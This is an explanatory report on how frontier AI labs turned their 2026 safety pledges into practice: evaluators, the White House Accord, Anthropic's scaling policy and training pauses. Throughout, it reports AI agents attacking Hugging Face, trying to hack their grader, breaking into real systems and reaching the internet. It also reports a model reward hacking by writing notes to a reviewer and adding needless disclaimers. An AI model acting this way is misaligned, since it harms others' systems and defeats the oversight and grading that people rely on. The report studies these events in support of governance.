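# How AI laboratories carry out their leaders' safety pledges: pauses, access and trade secrets

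## The pledges of 2026 and the people who must carry them out

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, whether or not its maker has released it to the public. Only a few companies, which the industry calls laboratories, build such models. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. In September 2026 several of their leaders made public promises about safety. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development and committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. At the end of the month, leaders of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and independent audits.

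Engineers, researchers, security staff and lawyers, not chief executives, configure training runs, issue laptops and draft confidentiality clauses. Their working rules determine what a pledge means in practice. Most of what the public knows about those rules comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI appear to have disclosed less.

### How a laboratory is divided

Names and borders differ between companies, and teams merge and split often, but the division of labour is broadly similar.

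A training run is one continuous process of training a model. Pre-training teams conduct the first and usually the largest run, in which the model learns to predict text and other data from an enormous collection. They control the data, the network's design and, with the infrastructure engineers, a great many chips for weeks or months. Reinforcement learning (RL) teams then train the resulting model further by rewarding success at tasks. For example, the model attempts a programming problem in a simulated workspace (an "environment"), a grading program scores the attempt, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Both kinds of team save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at one moment of its training, so that they can resume after a stop or return to an earlier state. A checkpoint contains the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who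 holds the weights can run the model.

Product engineers turn a checkpoint into a service and control who can use it, with what limits and filters. The company's own staff often use a model well before then, and a pledge about releases does not cover that use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, gives automating AI research as a leading example of a high-value internal use, and warns that a company could unknowingly hand this work to a system that covertly pursues its own goals.

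Safety researchers study whether models do what people want (alignment), try to work out what happens inside them, and test them for dangerous abilities. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, from July 2023, opens with a meeting where members of Anthropic's alignment team were planning a deliberately deceptive version of the company's model, Claude, to find out whether standard training would remove the deception. Such specialist teams can be small. Anthropic's societal impacts team, which studies how AI changes society, had nine members in a company of over 2,000 in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Queste nove persone proteggono il mondo dall'IA*.

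Safety staff also help write the documents that outsiders can check a company against. A safety framework is a published policy that ties capability thresholds to required safeguards; Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. A risk report assesses the dangers of the company's models, often in a fuller private version and a redacted public one. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a given activity is safe enough to go ahead. Safety researchers can recommend stopping a run, but usually only the team that owns the run, or an executive above that team, can stop it.

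Security staff guard the weights and the computer accounts, and may impose need-to-know access, which limits staff to the information their own tasks require. Lawyers write the contracts with outside evaluators, protect privileged communications, and must consider antitrust law whenever competitors discuss slowing down together. Executives divide the computing power among the teams and set release dates. The board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him. Anthropic's founders chose an unusual arrangement for their board. Vox reported in 2023 that they were ceding control of it to a group of experts with only a limited financial interest in the company's success.

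Keeping a single promise takes work from several teams. To bring in one outside evaluator, the security team must open accounts and decide what those accounts can access, the legal team must decide what the evaluator may publish, and RL engineers must find time to answer questions about runs in progress. Any one of these teams can deliver less than was promised without anyone deciding to break the promise.

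### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, without being told to, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents also tried to break into the program that was grading them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. The harm was small, but the episode showed that a laboratory could lose track of what its systems were doing to other people's computers.

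### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was the Hugging Face attack. The other was recursive self-improvement, the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he thought had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned than OpenAI's, could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

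Amodei's central demand is this: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." It gives no number or date, and "we" refers to the industry rather than a single company. He added that pacing does not mean halting training. He wants companies to take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He came closest to giving a figure when he said that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but he was estimating the benefit of a delay, not setting a target.

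The plan has three steps, and Anthropic took on only the first without waiting for anyone else. Under that step, each frontier company gives "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, who are employed by an outside body but work inside the laboratory to assess its models and safety practices. Their access to tools, systems and staff is roughly equal to that of the laboratory's own risk assessment team. Amodei gave them the job of checking that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess alignment during training as well as in finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his claim that they can check a company's conduct "at the level of nuts and bolts", meaning the detailed engineering work that a chief executive rarely looks at.

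Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) lists the practical terms given later in the essay: a desk, a badge, a company laptop, direct contact with employees, and a right to publish conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could still require sensitive information to be redacted from a report before publication, but it could not strike out a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Amodei's model was banking, where a regulator's supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison makes the pledge look a little stronger than it is, because Anthropic chose its evaluators, while a bank does not choose its supervisor. In his statement of the commitment, Amodei also specified no consequence if an evaluator found that the company had broken its word. When Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator later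 in September, it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

Infobae objected that this first step lets others watch but does not slow anything down. The text supports this reading. In September, Anthropic committed to being observed, and left slowing down to steps that depend on other parties.

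In step two, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, so Amodei wanted a waiver from the US government. Step three would extend coordination to authoritarian governments, especially China. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compared to SALT, the Cold War agreements that capped nuclear missiles.

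Neither step has a unit of measurement. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred the word "pacing" to "pause". The New Indian Express made the same point against the SALT comparison. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre that is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one that is answering questions. This is a serious difficulty for outside observers, but less so for someone inside with an account on the system, who can see what a run is for. Amodei called such embedded evaluators the key to verifying any pacing commitment. But even an evaluator who can see everything needs to know what speed would count as too fast.

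By November, Amodei (2026) had restated the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with democratic governments and industry governing the pace together in step two, rather than companies coordinating with government support as in the September version. He called a pause infeasible and undesirable, said that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and proposed legislation based on five principles, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He described some of Anthropic's voluntary actions as first steps towards that framework, which the company hoped to formalise over time.

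### What Altman and Musk agreed to

Altman answered the first essay the same day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, as quoted by The Indian Express, adding that the subject had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he called independent evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt the approach too. That was the only commitment in his post; he agreed with the aim of pacing but did not promise any specific slowdown. Some days later, OpenAI spoke in favor of "editorial independence" for assessors, Reuters reported. When Anthropic gave six evaluators their accounts in October, OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur,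 mais impose des limites*.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither he nor Altman had endorsed the whole plan. More importantly, Musk then added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public. A laboratory could then pace its releases while it kept training models and using the unreleased ones to build their successors, which is the process that alarmed Amodei. An RL team whose leaders said only "pacing" would not know whether they meant slowing training or only slowing releases.

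### The evaluators

Six outside organisations recur in what followed.

- METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced models and investigated the Hugging Face attack. It works with OpenAI, Google and Meta as well as Anthropic, and Tom's Hardware reports that it takes no funding from AI companies and lives on donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public institutions.
- Apollo Research, based in London, specialises in tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend.
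- Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for examining how AI systems behave and why.
- Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, the attempt to understand a model from its internal workings.
- SecureBio is a biosafety nonprofit, which UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* places among those conducting narrower reviews for Anthropic.
- Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and was Anthropic's choice in September as first embedded evaluator.

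### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, who signed instead of Altman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended but did not sign.

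The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length the four commitments each company makes. The company will run "robust internal controls" that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, particularly around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It will empower an internal team to ensure that the controls work and that the problems they reveal are fixed. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess the same controls. An independent committee of the board will oversee the arrangement and receive the reports.

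The first undertaking goes further than anything in Amodei's first step by promising an outcome. The controls are to ensure that a company's models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a promise that is hard to keep given the events of the summer. The rest of the undertaking covers procedures, and most of its adjectives are undefined. Nobody has specified how robust a control must be, or what makes an auditor independent of the company that hires it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the Accord establishes no common auditor and no single method of testing; the companies are to meet regularly and develop standards.

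In November Amodei wrote that the Accord "advocated similar steps" to his own commitment on evaluators, but the resemblance is loose. An auditor with no desk, no employee-like access and no right to publish could satisfy the Accord's third and fourth undertakings by visiting once a year, seeing what the company chooses to show and reporting privately to a board committee. None of the four undertakings concerns the speed of development, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, listed "press ahead" among the Accord's terms, next to "police yourselves".

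The Accord's advantage is its breadth. It commits Google, Meta and xAI to outside assessment, which only Anthropic and OpenAI had promised in the September exchange. The Accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories acknowledged that it may make sense to write the steps into law later.

### Promise and practice

Leaders may promise more than their companies deliver. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed conduct by Anthropic that he thought hard to reconcile with its stated aims, and the commentator Mowshowitz reproduces the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It includes heavy internal use of computing power to accelerate AI research, and the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it could not give sufficient assurance about risk. Amodei replied with his own list,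 which included aggressive filtering of biological content and the delay of Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the company, accepted that it had given up a good deal by making these choices. The two lists suggest that a laboratory can be more careful than it promised in one area and less careful in another during the same year, so judging a particular run or release is more useful than judging Anthropic as a whole.

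How much depends on the staff is disputed. Amodei's November essay rests on the view that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and that with the right choices they can be very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the operational excellence theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. If the theory is right, carrying out the pledges faithfully would remove most of the danger. If alignment is a harder problem than good operations can solve, a laboratory could follow every rule and still build something it cannot control. Execution matters in both cases, because a company that cannot follow its own rules will not manage the harder task of alignment.

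Staff can also want more caution than their leaders practise. Some weeks before Amodei's essay, 1,224 employees of frontier laboratories signed an open letter calling for the ability to pace development, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories included some of the people who would have to carry out a slowdown.

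## From a public promise to an internal rule

A promise on a chief executive's website has no effect in a data centre until somebody turns it into an order that an engineer can follow. The table shows an idealised version of the decisions this takes. Real companies skip steps or take them in a different order, and the names of the roles vary.

| Step | Who usually decides | What they decide | How meaning can be lost |
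|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Chief executive | The aim, and who should pursue it | Words such as "we" and "slow" suit every listener |
| Policy text | Policy staff and lawyers, then the board | Which sentences bind the company | A promise becomes a goal or a recommendation |
| Measurable threshold | Safety researchers | Which test result triggers action | The test covers part of the danger, or gives no clear answer |
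| Named owner | Executives | Who answers for compliance | The owner controls neither the chips nor the launch date |
| Instruction to a team | Head of a research or product group | Which jobs stop, change or wait | A manager picks the cheapest reading of an unclear order |
| Exception | The owner or an executive | Which work may go ahead anyway | The exempt category grows |
| Record | Engineers and compliance staff | What to log, and who may read it | Nobody can later check what happened |

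A promise can lose meaning very early when a company has made two and can choose which one to measure itself against. By 16 November, Altman's promise of employee-like access for evaluators had become a set of pilot agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented these agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

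When Anthropic (2026) introduced its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety plans, it described the contents as public goals rather than "hard commitments". Yet one goal sounds binding because it begins "We will establish an internal jailbreak-finding method" (a jailbreak is a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards).

The same goal is a good example of a record. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company set the goal on 19 February 2026, with a target date of 1 January 2027, and finished on 6 October 2026. Anthropic had also written down the test in advance. Its own method had to find at least as much as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for jailbreaks. Anthropic judged for itself whether it had passed, but readers can at least see what the test was.

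### A manager reads the September essay

Suppose an engineering manager at Anthropic read Amodei's call to slow capability improvements on the Saturday he published it and meant to act on it on Monday. She would need to know at least the following.

- Which runs does it cover? Pre-training the next model, RL on the current one and the small experiments that feed into both all improve capabilities. So does using an existing model to write training code, which is not a training run at all but is close to what worried Amodei most.
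- What measures the pace? She could count computing power, benchmark scores or releases. If her team used a tenth less computing power but found a better training method, the model might improve faster than before.
- Slower than what? A team that slowed slightly from its September pace could still be moving much faster than it had in the spring, before the acceleration that alarmed Amodei.
- Until when? He asked for "adequate time" for safety work, which is a condition and not a date, and somebody has to say when the company has met it.
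- Who may grant an exemption, and for what? Safety researchers need capable models for their own experiments, and a model that is better at coding also finds more security holes to patch.

The essay was more helpful about how to use the time gained. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, Amodei wanted companies to put more resources into operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation. The manager would know where to send people but not which work to take them from. Her launch plan would still have dates in it, and if she carried on as before, nobody could easily show that she had disobeyed.

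On 30 November Amodei said that after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on later models, as The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. A manager can follow this rule without a measure of capability or a baseline, because it specifies an activity and a number of days.

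She would still want to know who decides whether a model "advances the frontier" and on which day its training ended, which is not obvious when RL can continue long after a model has become useful. The exemption is even harder to apply. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter piece from Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between capabilities work and safety work. Amodei wrote that an evaluator could judge that line, but he did not say that anyone would check the 14 days, log which jobs used the new model or publish the log. Tech Trenches compares the rule to written instructions for a coding agent, which the agent can ignore, unlike a block built into the software. Judging by the published terms, the comparison is fair. Anthropic could enforce the rule by withholding the new model from accounts that do capabilities research, but it would still have to decide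 which accounts those were.

The rule is also much weaker than what Amodei wants from others. It sets a wait of 14 days, while he recommended 60 to 90. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei replied that Anthropic might lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. The difference is also partly because he proposed the longer wait as a law that would bind every frontier laboratory at once. But the 14-day wait may delay Anthropic very little if it would have spent much of that time testing the new model anyway.

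### Anthropic's scaling policy and the pledge to pause

A safety framework is supposed to settle the manager's questions in advance. In the first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote its commitments as conditionals. If a model reached a certain capability, such as knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, the company needed a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If the safeguards were not ready, work had to stop. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which says the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". This is much more useful to an engineer than "slow down" because it specifies a trigger, a consequence and a condition for starting again.

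The method worked for ASL-3, which Anthropic had defined in detail. The company built classifiers (programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers) to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and activated the safeguards in May 2025. By Anthropic's account, the policy helped make such safeguards a requirement for training and launching models, which led the growing organisation to build them faster. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, expecting to define them once it better understood more capable models.

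Version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic published on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes what replaced it. Anthropic now separates its own commitments, which apply whatever its competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. It still commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections, but protecting model weights against theft by states, previously a requirement at a higher level, is now a recommendation. The company also promised a risk report every three to six months explaining why it is going ahead with development and deployment.

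The new version makes a Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for overseeing compliance, and an outside party checks once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to existing risk, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic's group of outside experts.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, the capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were low-risk, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but that was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models appear before such studies finish. Second, governments had moved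 more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, some of the higher safeguards looked impossible for one company to build alone. The research organisation RAND considers its top standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

Williams and Freund also argue that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The people who interpreted the test results therefore had an interest in what those results were. This is a good argument against a badly designed trigger, but a weaker one against having a pause at all, since a company could give the decision about the threshold to somebody else.

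The old pledge was never quite unconditional. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second version widened this exception to cover a competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Few people seem to have read the pledge that way. Karnofsky (2026) accepted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had given an impression of "binding ourselves to the mast" and that Anthropic was responsible for it. He had led the work on the new version but was writing in a personal capacity. One critic, commenting on the copy of the post on the forum LessWrong, replied that it was more than an impression, because Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to account. If he is right, many of the staff misunderstood their company's central safety commitment,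 which had its exception in a footnote.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic had given up hard barriers to release and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable. He still preferred an open retreat to a quiet one just before a launch. Williams and Freund thought that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they had always doubted that it would really pause, and they valued the new reports. They also suggested promises that Anthropic could have kept on its own, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals.

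Under the old policy, crossing a threshold without the matching safeguards stopped the engineering manager's run unless someone invoked the exception. Under the new one, if this happens at the higher thresholds, senior people write a report and may decide to continue. Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining unilateral commitments.

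### Who decides at OpenAI

The thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can be specific. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity. This meant that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had suspected this in August but needed further tests to be confident.

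Under the version of the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of company staff examines the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. So the person who decides whether a model is safe enough is also responsible for getting it to market.

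OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review when a model moves from research to employee use and another when it moves from there to public use. But the company wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so a team lead cannot tell from the wording whether the group's review is compulsory.

In August, OpenAI stopped a large number of jobs related to Astra and to cybersecurity until they could meet a tougher standard, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It did so before it had finished rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, said teams had to bring their training runs up to the new requirements, and however long that took, "that's how long people are unable to proceed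 with their workloads", as Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes her. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the safety documents it thought every frontier RL run should require, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

Giving the order first and writing the rule later is reasonable in an emergency, and it was the more cautious choice. But outsiders had no published text to compare it with, so they could not have noticed if the company had later relaxed the order.

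Safeguards also need computing power, which has to come from other uses. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI had promised the same percentage to safety research three years earlier.

### The 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this work over four years. This pledge was much more exact than Amodei's call to slow down.

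In May 2024 Leike resigned. He wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported. Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI then closed the team and said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research.

Leike was leaving after a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders, and the company had not published figures that would let anyone check his account. But he was well placed to know how much computing power his team received. The public promise did not specify how much the team would get each quarter, who had to release it, or what would happen when a product launch needed the same chips. Without a rule for such conflicts, a safety team has to ask for its share every time and compete with teams that have customers waiting.

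OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, though Transformer described the promise as 20% of the company's total, which was a common reading. As the company buys more chips, the amount it promised becomes a smaller share of that total. When OpenAI closed the team, it also removed the only group with a clear reason to insist on the pledge.

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of its computing power for research and development had recently gone to safety work, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*. The company did not promise a level. The figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 20%, because the totals are different and each company decides what counts as safety. But if Anthropic keeps publishing it in the same way, its staff and outsiders will be able to see whether it falls.

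### Decoupling

When a formal policy stops governing daily work, sociologists call it decoupling, an idea John Meyer and Brian Rowan introduced in 1977 in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations adopt many of their rules and departments because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them. Meeting that expectation brings legitimacy, which brings money and support. But the rules often conflict with each other or with getting the work done. So the organisation publicly keeps the rules, lets its staff work as they need to, and avoids checking too closely how far the two differ. Managers assume in good faith that people are doing the right thing.

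This can happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan noticed that decoupled organisations tend to describe their goals as activities. In their example, a hospital promises to treat patients rather than cure them. A laboratory could similarly come to count risk reports instead of asking whether the risk had fallen. The theory also predicts that even an honest organisation will find close inspection uncomfortable, because it exposes differences that everyone had found convenient to leave alone.

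Sanna Ali and colleagues describe something similar at technology companies in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). They interviewed workers responsible for bringing AI ethics into product development, who said that policies, practices and outcomes did not match. Ethics was hard to prioritise when work centred on product launches, and hard to quantify in companies that reward people for improving metrics. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that the staff relied on. As a result, workers took a personal risk when they raised a problem. These interviews cannot show how common the pattern is, and the workers dealt with products, not the training of frontier models. But the 20% promise fits their account closely. Leike complained that products came first, and a reorganisation then dissolved his team.

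When OpenAI stopped its teams' jobs in August, its practice was stricter than its published policy. By contrast, if Williams and Freund are right that Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, Anthropic's practice was already less strict than its policy, and Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy brought the two into line by changing the policy. That change made the document more honest but did not make any training run safer.

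### What pulls an instruction off course

Launch dates are the most immediate pressure because they are often more specific than safety instructions. Tech Trenches emphasizes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models ten days before it listed its shares in November. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model released ten days after the essay must have been almost finished when he wrote it, and Tech Trenches concedes that it cannot prove anyone chose the dates. Anthropic was also holding back the general release of some newer models. Still, the dates suggest that a call for slower development had little visible effect on products already in development, which are what most product teams work on.

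Competition gives people a respectable reason to carry on. According to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*, Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that many safety researchers want to do what is right for the world but feel their companies are trapped in a race. If a company stops, less scrupulous rivals take its place, and if it continues, it may help cause enormous harm. Anthropic used much the same reasoning when it dropped the pledge to pause. An engineer who wants an exemption can therefore use the argument in the company's own policy.

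In his November essay Amodei described a competitive pressure that works the other way. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he claims that rivals almost always become more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it. Mowshowitz thought this generally useful but suspected that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Recruitment rewards practices that candidates have heard of, so it gives companies much less incentive to have a rule about which internal jobs may use a new model.

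Anthropic filed its public prospectus on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. Employees who hold shares in a company that is about to list have a personal financial interest in its growth, and the prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. This does not prove that any team ignored an instruction. Investors did not clearly punish caution, either. The shares rose about 10% on the day Amodei announced the 14-day rule and a delay to the next pre-training run, although an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forces some funds to buy it.

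Tech Trenches found the training delay in Anthropic's prospectus, five weeks before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. Nobody outside Anthropic could check the original schedule, but even this critic believed that the company had delayed the run, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties.

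## Pausing and restarting training runs

Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped some of their own work several times in 2026, but neither stopped all of it. During one month-long pause, Anthropic's engineers could not change the tasks their models trained on. Another began when OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on. How much a pause slows a company depends on which jobs stop and how the company then uses the chips.

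### What stops when a run stops

A program called a scheduler assigns the chips in a laboratory's large clusters to jobs. An RL run needs several kinds of job at once. Some chips run the current model so that it can attempt tasks, which engineers call inference, and others then update the weights. Any code the model writes for a task runs in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from everything else. Pre-training needs no sandboxes because the model only processes data the company has already collected. Engineers can therefore stop RL on coding tasks by switching off the sandboxes, while leaving pre-training running.

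OpenAI did something close to this on 20 July, after it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the container service for training (containers are a common way to build sandboxes) and later restored it with many more restrictions, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). It also stopped frontier-model inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

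A stopped run loses only the work done since its last checkpoint, but engineers sometimes choose to restart from an earlier one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of RL training on Mythos Preview in February. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It had also learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Both were signs of reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the task. Anthropic restarted from a checkpoint that predated these behaviors and changed the training environments that had produced them.

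After a run halts, the scheduler can give its chips to the next job in the queue. The chips sit idle only if nobody has other work for them, which is rare at a laboratory. The company pays for them in either case.

Restarting a training run takes more judgement than stopping one. In July, OpenAI's staff reviewed each stopped job to decide whether it could safely resume. For later emergencies, the company set up a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It did not explain who must agree before the activity restarts.

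### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI resumed RL training and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after its latest pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic's latest pause was still in effect in early December. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that the company has postponed the pre-training of its next model until January, and that Amodei said he would extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by then.

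| Company and start | Trigger | What stopped | Duration | Outside the pause | Condition for restarting | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | New RL environments arrived faster than staff could vet them | Changes to production RL environments | About a month | Training itself | Every repaired environment had to pass a new review | None disclosed |
| Anthropic, April | Growing exposure to attack | Most new product features; about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy | Most teams finished by early summer | Some new features | Strict exit criteria for each team | None disclosed |
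| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face attack | RL on its latest models "intended for deployment" | Two weeks | Some other research | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring | None disclosed |
| OpenAI, summer | The same attack, then concern about Astra | Its largest planned frontier RL run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations | New safety and security requirements in place | None disclosed |
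| OpenAI, 7 August | Signs that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | Astra and cyber jobs below a new security standard | Varied by job | Jobs that met the standard | Move to a more secure environment | None disclosed |
| Anthropic, summer | Claude models broke into real systems during tests | External cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly internal ones | Over by 31 August | Evaluations in other fields | New containment and monitoring rules, which partners also had to accept | None disclosed |
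| Anthropic, summer | The same incidents | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | Lower-risk environments | A program that detects escape attempts; manual review for some environments | None disclosed |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool-using work on its "most capable" models | 11 days | Less capable models | Security tests and repairs; no internet access during training | None disclosed |
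| Anthropic, November | No incident; a higher standard for the next generation | Pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks | Current models | Enough progress by January, in Anthropic's view | None disclosed |

Some press accounts make the order of events unclear. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the 150 engineers alongside the pauses that followed the summer's incidents, but Anthropic had begun moving them in April. It did so because Mythos was capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers and because the company's own use of agents had outgrown its controls. Researchers also temporarily left pre-training and RL to work on safeguards. This was probably Anthropic's largest staff reassignment that year, and it was not a response to any public promise to slow down.

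NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September as the date of the event that triggered OpenAI's pause that month. This looks like a misprint, because eleven days before 1 October is 20 September.

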